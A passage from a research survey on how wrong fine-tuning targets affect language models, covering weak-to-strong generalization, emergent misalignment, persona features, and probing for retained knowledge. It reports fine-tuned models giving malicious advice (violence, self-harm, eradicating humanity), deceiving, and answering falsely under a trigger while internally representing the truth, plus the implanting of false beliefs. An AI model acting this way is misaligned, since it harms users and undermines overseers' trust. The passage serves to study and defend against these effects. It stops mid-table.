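The training method can matter more than the choice of student. Burns and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, even where they contradict the teacher's. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. In a later Anthropic experiment, described in *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two people spent a week improving existing methods and reached a PGR of 23% on chat data with a 4-billion-parameter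 student. Copies of Anthropic's model Claude then worked for a total of 800 hours and reached 97%. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the improvement disappeared when Anthropic tried the method in production.

### Errors that the student can imitate

Burns and colleagues also tested which kinds of error a student overcomes. They trained simple linear classifiers on a pre-trained model's internal representations of science questions. The teacher classifier could use only some of the features, while the student could use all of them. The student could therefore reproduce all the teacher's decisions, right or wrong.

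In this setting, the student barely outperformed its teacher. The researchers then replaced the teacher's labels with correct ones and flipped enough at random to keep the error rate the same. This time the student was substantially more accurate than its labels. In a third version, they added random errors to the labels of an imperfect teacher. The student overcame the random errors but copied the teacher's own, so it ended up about as accurate as the teacher's original labels.

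When the researchers flipped the labels of the longest questions, the errors followed an easy rule to learn, and the student soon copied them. With random flips at the same rate, the student often kept improving throughout training. The pre-trained representations and the student's capacity were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the errors. Full fine-tuning gave similar results.

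They took this to an extreme by adding to each question a sentence that stated the teacher's answer. The student could now match the teacher's labels by repeating that answer. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, even though the labels, the student and its pre-training had not changed.

Pre-training could even make some errors easier to imitate. Burns and colleagues point out that their student models had probably learned little in pre-training about how weak language models go wrong. Human writing contains many human mistakes, so a model trained on it may predict a human annotator's errors more easily than those of a small model. If so, these experiments underestimate the risk from human errors.

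### Why a student can outperform its teacher

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a result that links the student's improvement to the errors it cannot copy. They call the remaining difference between the student's answers and the teacher's labels the misfit. Under their assumptions,

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

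where all three terms are averages of squared differences. If the teacher's error is 10 and the misfit is 4, the student's error is at most 6.

For example, suppose the right answers lie on a straight line and the student can only learn straight lines. If the teacher's labels zigzag around the correct line, the student cannot reproduce the zigzags and fits a line through the middle of them, so the misfit is large and the student is much more accurate than the teacher. If the teacher's labels lie on a different straight line, the student can copy them exactly, so the misfit is zero and the student inherits the whole error.

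In the proof, each possible set of answers is a point in space. The points the student can reach form a region that contains the truth, and training moves the student to the point in that region nearest to the teacher. If the region is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points, the lines from the student to the teacher and to the truth form an angle of at least 90 degrees. The inequality then follows from Pythagoras' theorem.

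Pre-training affects the theorem's result through the shape of the region. Good representations allow a simple final layer to express the truth but not the teacher's mistakes. This agrees with the image experiments by Zhu and colleagues, in which a linear classifier on pre-trained features was accurate and robust. The convexity assumption holds if fine-tuning changes only the last linear layer, but not if it changes the whole network. The theorem also assumes unlimited data, although a second version adds correction terms for limited data and for students that can only approximate the truth. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) removes the convexity assumption and extends the analysis to cross-entropy, the loss used for language models.

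In theory, a student can outperform its teacher even with no pre-training. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, studied networks in which the student is stronger only because it is wider. In the best case, the student's error shrinks as the square of the teacher's, so halving the teacher's error cuts the student's to a quarter. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) considers a student with the same capacity as its teacher. With limited data, even this student cannot copy the teacher perfectly. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, found that with plenty of data, a student corrects its teacher's labels early in training but can get worse later.

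*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) gives a theoretical model of how pre-training reduces the number of examples a student needs from a weak teacher. The student has to find one direction in a space of d dimensions, and pre-training has already narrowed the search to s of them. The number of examples needed then grows roughly as s^(3/2) and does not depend on d. Ignoring constant factors, with d = 10,000 and s = 100, the student needs about 1,000 examples, while any method that has to search all d dimensions needs at least about 10,000. The teacher's errors still limit how precisely the student can find the direction.

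### Checkpoints from a single pre-training run

Comparing a pre-trained network with an untrained one shows the total effect of pre-training. To see how that effect develops, researchers can fine-tune checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in pre-training. The checkpoints all have the same size and design.

In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of pre-training checkpoints from two families of open language models, Pythia and OLMo, on labels from weaker models. Early checkpoints did not outperform the weaker models, but later ones did. The change was fairly abrupt and came as the models began to represent concepts as simple directions in their internal states.

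Their theory explains the change with a model that has to move towards the truth while a biased teacher pulls it off course. Let r be the distance from the truth. Close enough to the truth, the pull in the right direction is at least

μr² − φr

where μ measures how strongly the task itself guides the model and φ is the largest bias that the teacher adds. The pull is positive as long as r is greater than φ/μ. The model therefore keeps improving until it is about that far from the truth, and then the teacher's bias stops it.

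The formula applies only within a region around the truth. The proof guarantees a region between 0.6 and 6.1 degrees wide, depending on the network, but in simulations the region extended to about 50 degrees. A model with random weights almost always starts outside it. In this theory, pre-training brings the model into the region, and the remaining error depends on the teacher.

These experiments come closest to showing how pre-training affects robustness in language models, but outperforming the teacher is an ambiguous test of robustness. An early checkpoint may fail to outperform its teacher because it learned the teacher's errors, or because it could not have learned the task even from correct labels. In Yao and colleagues' theory, a model with random weights fails even when every label is correct. Comparing each checkpoint with the same checkpoint fine-tuned on correct labels, as in the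 PGR formula, would separate the two explanations.

Studies can also vary the content of pre-training while keeping the fine-tuning data fixed. Two that used harmful fine-tuning examples found that pre-training content had limited effects. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that harmful examples made models misbehave more widely regardless of how AI was described in their pre-training text. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that the mix of pre-training data affected how far misbehaviour spread on a hard task but not on an easy one.

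### When more pre-training makes a model easier to damage

More pre-training can also make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Springer, Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on ordinary instruction data. The base model kept improving throughout pre-training. But after fine-tuning, the checkpoint pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% lower on several standard tests than the one pre-trained on 2.3 trillion, and about the same as one pre-trained on 1.5 trillion. The researchers call this catastrophic overtraining.

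Their explanation is that longer pre-training makes a model's abilities more sensitive to changes in its weights. To test this, they pre-trained small models on between 4 and 128 billion tokens, then added random numbers of a fixed average size to the weights. The models with more pre-training lost more of their ability to predict ordinary text. They also lost more of it when fine-tuned at a fixed learning rate.

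A model's performance after such a change to its weights depends on how good it was before and how much the change damaged it. Early in pre-training, the model improves faster than its sensitivity to the change grows, so more pre-training helps. Later, the improvement slows while the sensitivity keeps growing, and eventually the added damage outweighs the gain. This happens earlier in pre-training when the change to the weights is larger.

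The argument applies to any change to the weights, not only to changes caused by wrong targets. The experiments added random numbers to the weights or fine-tuned on instruction data that had not been deliberately corrupted. Springer and colleagues did not find the effect in OLMo models with 7 billion parameters, at least up to 3 trillion tokens of pre-training.

The cause may be how pre-training ends rather than how long it lasts. Developers usually lower the learning rate during pre-training, so later checkpoints of OLMo-1B also had a lower learning rate. Springer and colleagues removed this difference in their small models by lowering the rate to zero in every run. But according to *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026), lowering the rate itself makes a model more fragile. It leaves the weights where the loss rises steeply in some directions,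 so even a small change during fine-tuning makes the model forget more.

Wrong targets could make this problem worse. A model with more pre-training should assign a false answer a lower probability, so training on it would change the weights more. If the weights are also more sensitive, the same false target could do more damage. But better representations make the correct pattern easier to learn from the remaining examples, as they did for the image classifiers. We cannot tell from theory which effect is stronger in a language model.

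Apparently nobody has published an experiment that fine-tunes successive checkpoints of one language model on identical data with a controlled share of wrong targets. Springer and colleagues used successive checkpoints but added no errors, and Yao and colleagues used whatever errors their weaker models made. An experiment could fine-tune every checkpoint on a clean dataset and on copies of it with random or systematic errors at several rates. The gap between the clean and corrupted results at each checkpoint would show whether more pre-training makes wrong targets less harmful, and for which kinds of error. Pythia and OLMo already have public checkpoints that could be used for this.

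## Wrong targets that change behaviour on other subjects

Most experiments so far tested models on the subject of their fine-tuning data or on general knowledge. Wrong targets can also make a model behave badly in conversations about unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. A misaligned model acts against people's interests or its developers' intentions, for example by encouraging crime.

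### From insecure code to bad advice

Betley, Tan and colleagues first demonstrated the effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programs, paired with code that contained undisclosed security flaws. The resulting model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. It suggested violence as a way to make money quickly, told users to electrocute themselves and argued for the eradication of humanity. A copy trained on secure code did not do this. Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that the rate of malicious answers was 20% on eight questions that the researchers had picked for their interesting answers, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

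In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of eight other fields also led to broad misalignment, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each field, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers, and fine-tuned it on one set of answers at a time. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

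Training on subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than training on obvious ones. The subtle errors contained more technical detail and were harder to spot than obvious ones, such as telling someone never to see a doctor. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, because models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd or satirical answers, which the researchers classed as incoherent and replaced with new samples.

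The share of wrong answers needed to cause misalignment varied by field. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and wrong answers in sets of 6,000 and found that subtly wrong health advice caused mild misalignment when it made up 25% of the data, but insecure code did so only at 75%. These shares are not safe limits, since much smaller amounts of deliberately poisoned data changed models' behaviour in earlier work.

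These errors are more systematic than random. The false claims differ between answers, but all the answers mislead the user, and a model can learn to do that as a general rule. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on ordinary human-written data, broad misalignment appeared only if the resulting model was also slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

The broad misbehaviour was also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues continued training the insecure-code model on either secure code or correct health advice. After 35 steps of four examples each, misaligned answers had fallen to 0.1% with secure code and 0.5% with health advice. (The paper gives the number of examples needed as 120 in one place and 200 in another.) But the model retrained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so the health advice had not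 fully undone what the model had learned about code.

### The GPT-4o error-rate study

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, tested more error rates by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples about programming, finance, health or law, with 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the targets wrong. The errors were obvious or subtle, except in programming, where they were all obvious. A language model graded the answers to 100 new questions in the same field. They also tested for broad misalignment, using questions on other subjects.

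The paper contradicts itself on the main result. The abstract has 10–25% wrong data "dramatically degrade domain performance and not moral alignment". The conclusion describes a dramatic drop in both performance and safety at just 10%. The results section calls the effects of 10–25% wrong data "insignificant" for both. The detailed figures for obvious errors agree with the results section:

| Wrong targets | Code, bad answers | Finance, bad answers | Health, bad answers | Law, bad answers | Harmful on other subjects, finance model | Harmful on other subjects, law model |
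|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 0% | 0% |
| 75% | 29 | 57 | 55 | 41 | 9.5% | 2.3% |
| 90% | 49 | 84 | 75 | 90 | 22.5% | 29.7% |

The counts below are of answers graded poor or dangerous, out of about 100 per model. With 25% of the targets obviously wrong, the finance and health models gave no bad answers. The code model gave five, but GPT-4o gave four without any fine-tuning, so the difference could easily be chance. The samples are also too small to rule out a slight increase, since a model that would give bad answers 3% of the time on average has about a 5% chance of giving none in 100.

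The claim of dramatic damage may come from the number of answers that received the highest grade, "excellent". GPT-4o gave 89 excellent finance answers before fine-tuning, 16 after fine-tuning with 10% wrong targets, and 14 with 25%. Since the additional errors hardly mattered, fine-tuning itself probably caused much of the fall, perhaps because the model imitated plainer answers. Ouyang and colleagues cannot separate the effect of fine-tuning from the effect of wrong targets, because they never fine-tuned a model on entirely correct data. The point for 100% correct data in their graphs shows GPT-4o without fine-tuning.

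The paper's tables also contain mistakes:

- The figures for broad misalignment in the health models are an exact copy of the finance figures, down to the names of the models. This leaves no usable result for the field in which Wang and colleagues found an effect at 25%.
- A column for the percentage of aligned answers shows 0 wherever a model gave no poor or dangerous answers. The correct value is presumably 100.
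- The grades for subtle errors in finance and health add up to about 50 answers per model instead of 100, without an explanation.

Subtle errors caused more broad misalignment than obvious ones only at the highest error rate, although Ouyang and colleagues describe subtle errors as especially harmful. When 90% of the targets were wrong, the finance model gave harmful answers on other subjects 38.9% of the time if the errors were subtle and 22.5% if they were obvious. At 75%, the rates were 5.0% for subtle errors and 9.5% for obvious ones.

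Ouyang and colleagues' code models never gave harmful answers on other subjects, even with 90% of their targets wrong, whereas Wang and colleagues found mild misalignment at 75%. One possible reason is that Ouyang and colleagues tested at temperature zero, which hides occasional misbehaviour.

Within each field, obvious errors added few or no bad answers up to a rate of 25%, about one in ten at 50%, and many more above that. This roughly fits the averaging argument. At 50%, the data contain as much bad advice as good, and GPT-4o's existing tendency to give good advice may explain why it still did so about nine times in ten. The general pattern is the most reliable finding. The exact thresholds are less certain, because the paper does not report how much results varied across the three runs of each experiment.

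### How general the effect is

Several studies in 2026 questioned how common and how robust emergent misalignment is. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then compared how the copies completed 240 sentences. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship. The copy trained on insecure code wrote that it would confront the person with a gun, make them beg for their life and pull the trigger.

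GPT-4o again became misaligned. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, two of the largest, became misaligned in both training runs, while three others did so in one. Across all 13 models, larger ones changed more, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and the effect. This relationship depends mainly on the models above 200 billion parameters, and the size of GPT-4o is an outside estimate.

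The misalignment usually appeared late in training. In five of the seven affected runs, Schreiber and Goldstein could stop training before it appeared and keep at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. In the other two they could keep 75% and 87%. The task was to write insecure code, so these models had already learned to do that but did not yet misbehave on other subjects.

Early stopping did not prevent misalignment in models trained on bad medical advice. All 12 became misaligned, on average after 39% of their progress on the task, and none reached 90% first. The researchers point out that reckless medical advice is close in meaning to test questions about harm and safety. Some of the misbehaviour may therefore be a fairly ordinary extension of the training data. The overtraining explanation in the paper's title fits the results for insecure code much better than those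 for bad medical advice.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that learning bad advice was hard to separate from becoming misaligned on other subjects. When they trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on risky financial advice, its misalignment on other subjects grew as its training loss fell. Changing how the learning rate rose and fell during training did not produce a model that learned the advice equally well but behaved much better on other subjects.

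A quick recovery can also be misleading. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on risky and safe financial advice. The risky advice made the model misaligned, but just 40 safe examples reversed the effect, and a second round of risky advice did not bring it back. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the second round made the model misaligned again, so its apparent immunity had depended on the superficial difference in length. The experiments confirmed that risky advice causes misalignment, but they covered only one model and mainly one dataset.

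Fine-tuning can also produce misaligned answers when none of the targets are wrong. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports rates of 5.9% after training on aesthetic preferences and 4.5% after training on scatological ones, about the same as earlier work found for insecure code. In experiments by Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, training on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted human answers to chemistry questions caused broad misalignment, although the downvoted answers caused more. Comparing a model trained on wrong answers with the original model alone can therefore exaggerate the harm done by the errors. A better comparison is with a copy fine-tuned on good answers to the same questions.

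### What accuracy on the trained task leaves out

A model's score on its fine-tuning task can be a very poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. In one of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task after eight of 40 training steps and was still about as well aligned as the copy trained on secure code. Its alignment then fell sharply, although it had little of the task left to learn. Across their models, progress on the task had almost no correlation with alignment (0.07 on average) but a stronger one (0.62) with the loss of accuracy on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions.

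Testing with a few general questions can also miss misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes GPT-4o models fine-tuned on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. When the prompt included a coding instruction resembling the training data, the models gave more misaligned answers as the share of insecure code increased. Harmless examples can therefore hide misalignment that returns with prompts like these. On some individual questions, misalignment was worst at an intermediate share of insecure code, so a threshold such as 25% or 75% depends on the test questions as well as the training data.

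Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, introduced a benchmark that measures eight behaviours separately. They are toxic content, hostility to humans, help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, false factual claims, and sycophancy, which is excessive agreement with the user. The benchmark excludes questions on the subject of the fine-tuning data. For each behaviour, it calculates

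Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

so that 0 means no change and 1 means that the model always misbehaves. If deceptive answers rise from 50% to 75%, for example, Δ is 0.5.

The researchers fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause misalignment. Models trained on wrong mathematics gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions from the original study, but their deception score rose by 0.31. Models trained on insecure code also gave no misaligned answers to those questions, but their discrimination score rose by 0.18. The usual misalignment rate correlated strongly with the average change (0.84) but was a poor guide to which behaviours had changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour.

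Copies trained on good answers to the same questions barely changed, so the wrong answers caused most of the harm here. Averaged over all datasets and behaviours, the change ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relationship to size. The lack of a clear relationship does not rule out Schreiber and Goldstein's result for insecure code, because the largest of the eight models had only 70 billion parameters. The two extremes are hard to interpret. Ministral lost almost seven points on tests of general ability, which may account for some of its wrong answers, and LoRA could change only part of Qwen3.8-27B, which has an unusual design. Each model was trained only once on each dataset.

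### Characters learned in pre-training

The leading explanation for emergent misalignment builds on the idea that a model learns to simulate many characters in pre-training, some of them malicious. Strengthening a malicious character lowers the fine-tuning loss because it makes the bad answers in the data more probable. The character's other habits then appear in conversations on other subjects.

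Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many features. They trained it on the model's activity on pre-training text. Of 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on wrong answers, then strengthened each one in the original model. The feature that caused the most misalignment was most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Several others were active on sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

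Strengthening the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models, which is good evidence that the feature helps cause the behaviour. The feature became more active when only 5% of the training data were wrong. The models gave no misaligned answers in the tests at that level, so the feature might serve as an early warning. A version of GPT-4o without safety training was about as susceptible to fine-tuning on wrong answers as the ordinary version, so the effect can't just be a loss of safety training.

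It is harder to show that particular pre-training texts are responsible. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models and searched a million web documents for the text most closely connected with those features. The search returned stories about villains, domination and harmful power. Fine-tuning on these stories did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a model had written from the same material did. The content was not enough without the form of an assistant's answer or a model's phrasing.

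Other researchers doubt that the model adopts a general character. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that models gave more malicious answers to test questions that were closer to the fine-tuning data in the base model's internal representations. The correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73. They also found no single direction of misalignment shared by different models. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, trained models on harmful answers that combined one of three subjects with one of four tasks, such as giving advice or summarizing. Misalignment spread more easily to a new subject than to a new task. For instance, a model trained on harmful medical tutoring would misbehave more when tutoring in finance than when criticizing a medical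 text.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep its characters distinct. These accounts partly overlap, since a character may be easier to bring out in situations that resemble the training data. On all of them, pre-training helps determine how far the harm spreads, rather than simply protecting the model. In small models that Askin and colleagues trained from scratch on artificial data, misalignment spread more widely from tasks the model had learned well. Fine-tuning also does more than return a model to its earlier behaviour. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues compared misaligned models with their pre-trained versions question by question and found only a weak correlation of about 0.3.

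### Changing how pre-training text describes AI

In January 2026, *Alignment Pretraining* reported experiments that changed the pre-training text. The researchers trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each on about 550 billion tokens. One model had ordinary web text, and another had the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The last two had ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other. The tests described situations in which an AI assistant could choose between an aligned action and a misaligned one.

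| Pre-training text | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the invented documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| With AI systems behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| With AI systems behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped more than removing discussion of AI, and it also helped in situations that the invented documents did not cover. The difference remained after all four models went through SFT on 2.15 million conversations, followed by training on pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with ordinary pre-training then chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, while the model with good examples chose it 9% of the time. Even the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI systems ended up better aligned than the ordinary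 one. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away.

Fine-tuning on any one of three datasets (bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations for extreme sports) made all four models broadly misaligned. Even the model that had behaved best beforehand recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. Good pre-training text had improved that model's starting behaviour but had not made it resistant to bad targets.

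The experiment does not rule out the explanation based on characters, because it changed only text about AI and other non-human intelligences. All four models were still trained on text about human villains, criminals and swindlers, and the features found in GPT-4o responded to characters of this kind. Removing such characters from the pre-training text would be a more direct test, but it would also remove much of what a model needs to recognize bad behaviour.

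## Whether knowledge survives training on wrong targets

A model that gives wrong answers after fine-tuning may have lost the right ones, or it may still hold them but no longer use them. Its score can be the same in both cases, but a little training may restore unused knowledge, whereas the model would have to learn lost facts again.

Researchers have two main ways to test whether a model fine-tuned on wrong answers still retains the right ones. They can look for the right answer in the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing text. They can also train the model a little more, or undo part of the fine-tuning, and check whether the right answers return.

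### Reading answers from the activations

The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations without changing the model itself. If x is the list of numbers from one layer, the probe computes

s = w · x + b

and classifies a statement as true if s is positive. Researchers fit w and b on statements they know to be true or false, then test the probe on new ones. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier of this kind that was right about 94% of new statements, using one layer of Llama-3-8B.

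In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) used probes on models they had trained to make systematic errors. They wrote 12 sets of two-choice questions and gave each set a rule for plausible mistakes. In the addition set, for example, the rule accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high. The targets were correct when the prompt mentioned Alice and followed the rule when it mentioned Bob. The researchers fine-tuned eight base models on each set separately, which gave 96 models.

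They then trained probes only on prompts with Alice, where the truth and the model's answer were the same, so a probe could learn to track either one. To find out which it had learned, they tested it on prompts with Bob. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true example above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5.

In the middle layers, the probes' outputs mostly matched the correct answers. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts. On Bob's questions that were harder than any in the probe's training data, a probe trained to predict Bob's answers scored 0.53 and one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The best method scored 0.79, recovering about three-quarters of the gap between those two scores. In later layers, the probes' outputs sometimes matched the model's wrong answers instead,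 which fits the April 2026 finding that wrong targets change the later layers most.

These models still had to give the right answers for Alice, so their training favored keeping that knowledge in a way that a dataset with only wrong targets would not. The experiment shows that a model can represent the truth while giving a false answer, but not that it will do so after ordinary training on errors. The same limit applies to *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026), which tested a model trained to answer wrongly unless the prompt contained a trigger. Its method identified the right option 85% of the time, but only 39% of the time after a procedure for removing knowledge, about as often as for questions the model had never known.

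Du and colleagues' experiment avoids this problem because their small transformers never saw the right answers to the mislabelled questions. After the model had memorized wrong answers to its two-fact questions, a probe could still find the right one more than 30% of the time, compared with 5% by guessing. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) reports that deep networks trained on corrupted labels also keep useful information in their intermediate layers, even when they answer new questions poorly. Editing the weights just before the output let the networks use some of this information in their answers.

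### What a probe cannot prove

A probe may work out the right answer itself rather than read it from the model. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) describes probes that found the correct result of a calculation when the model got it wrong, but warns that they may have learned to do the arithmetic from the two numbers. For addition, Du and colleagues avoided this problem by passing the intermediate activations directly to the model's own final step, which required no new training. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes another safeguard, which is to train a second probe on shuffled labels that it can only memorize. If the second probe does as well as the first, the first probe's success is weak evidence about the model.

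A probe may also detect the effects of fine-tuning rather than the truth. For *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned two copies of each of five models, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong answers. Probes separated the copies' activations almost perfectly, but they also separated those of two copies fine-tuned on random data that did not differ in correctness. When Zolfaghari reworded the questions in the original test, the probes' AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59. Zolfaghari points out that even perfect separation would not show that the copy trained on wrong answers still held the right ones.

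A model can store knowledge in a form that a linear classifier cannot detect, so a probe's failure also doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) found this even in pre-trained models, which could recall some kinds of facts that probes detected poorly.

Their main experiment shows how a model can learn consistently odd answers by using what it already knows. They replaced the name of each continent with an arbitrary animal, so the target for Paris was "crab" and the target for Tokyo was "zebra". They did not tell the model the rule. A model that then answers "crab" for a new city, Munich, must have used its knowledge that Munich and Paris are on the same continent. Across 70 kinds of fact and 11 models, success on new cases correlated strongly (0.87 to 0.92) with how well a probe could read the original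 fact before fine-tuning. However, the prompts presented the animals as details from a novel, so the targets did not directly contradict what the model knew.

### When a falsehood takes the place of a fact

*Knowingly Wrong* compares a probe's ratings of the true and false versions of a fact before and after fine-tuning on the false one. The fine-tuned models all asserted the falsehood, but they differed in how much higher the probe still rated the true version. The researchers saw no clear loss of knowledge.

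Training on many documents can change a model more deeply. *Believe It or Not* fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents about one falsehood, such as that cakes are baked at 450 °F (the usual temperature is 350 °F), mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. It then tested whether the model used the falsehood in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, whether it defended the falsehood when challenged, and whether probes rated the falsehood like genuine knowledge. Plausible falsehoods often passed all three tests. Most survived even when a prompt told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should reason from first principles.

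Training implanted falsehoods less firmly when they contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. The model could evidently still draw on the true law when criticizing the text but not when solving problems, so a single question would have given a misleading picture of what it knew.

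### Answers that return after a little training

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) used retraining to test whether a model had really forgotten what it had learned. They pre-trained a model on six facts about each of 100,000 invented people, then fine-tuned it to answer questions about them. Next, they fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

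To see whether the facts had survived, the researchers fine-tuned copies of the model from different points in this training for one epoch on half of the original questions. They tested each copy on the other half, whose answers it could not have learned from the retraining. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for copies from the first 150 steps and to 96% for the final model. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model had mostly lost its "task alignment", its ability to apply what it knew to the questions. They call such a loss spurious forgetting.

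Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain how a fact can disappear from a model's answers but remain in its weights. They trained small transformers on two groups of invented people, with each group's hometowns, employers and other attributes drawn from its own lists. They then fine-tuned the models on new people whose attributes came only from the second group's lists. Recall of facts about the first group collapsed, partly recovered as the models learned the new facts, and then slowly declined. The fine-tuning data never mentioned the first group, so the recovery must have come from knowledge that survived the collapse.

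For each old fact a, the researchers divided the change in the model's scores for the possible answers after t training steps into two parts:

z_a(t) − z_a(0) = c(t) + v_a(t)

Here c is the average change across old facts of the same type, such as hometowns, and v_a is the rest of the change for an individual fact. The shared part c pushed all the old facts towards the answers in the second list. Subtracting c removed the collapse and left only the slow decline.

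Palit and colleagues found something similar in OLMo 2 1B, a pre-trained model. Fine-tuning it on new facts lowered its recall of old ones. Removing the strongest single direction from the change in each weight matrix restored most of the lost recall, while removing a random direction of the same size made no difference.

Both studies used true fine-tuning targets, and the damage came from learning new facts. If wrong targets work the same way, a consistent error should act mainly through the shared part and be fairly easy to reverse, while thousands of unrelated falsehoods should do more lasting damage to the model's knowledge of individual facts. The quick reversal of emergent misalignment in GPT-4o fits the first prediction, but neither study tested these predictions.

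### Resetting the weights

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, undid part of the fine-tuning directly. They fine-tuned five LLaMA models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on factual questions with true answers, and grouped the training facts by how often the base model already got them right. Models trained on 240 examples did best, and those trained on 1,920 scored up to 14 points lower.

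The 14-point figure exaggerates the effect of quantity. The exact difference, 13.69 points for LLaMA-3-8B, comes from comparing 1,920 unknown facts with 240 facts that the base model got right 25% to 50% of the time. The drop was about nine or ten points when both sets contained unknown facts, and only half a point when both contained partly known facts.

Ye and colleagues then ranked the weights of LLaMA-3-8B by how much fine-tuning had changed them and reset the most changed ones to the values they had before fine-tuning.

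| Share of weights reset | 240 unknown facts | 1,920 unknown facts | 240 partly known facts | 1,920 partly known facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 45.0% | 59.3% | 58.8% |
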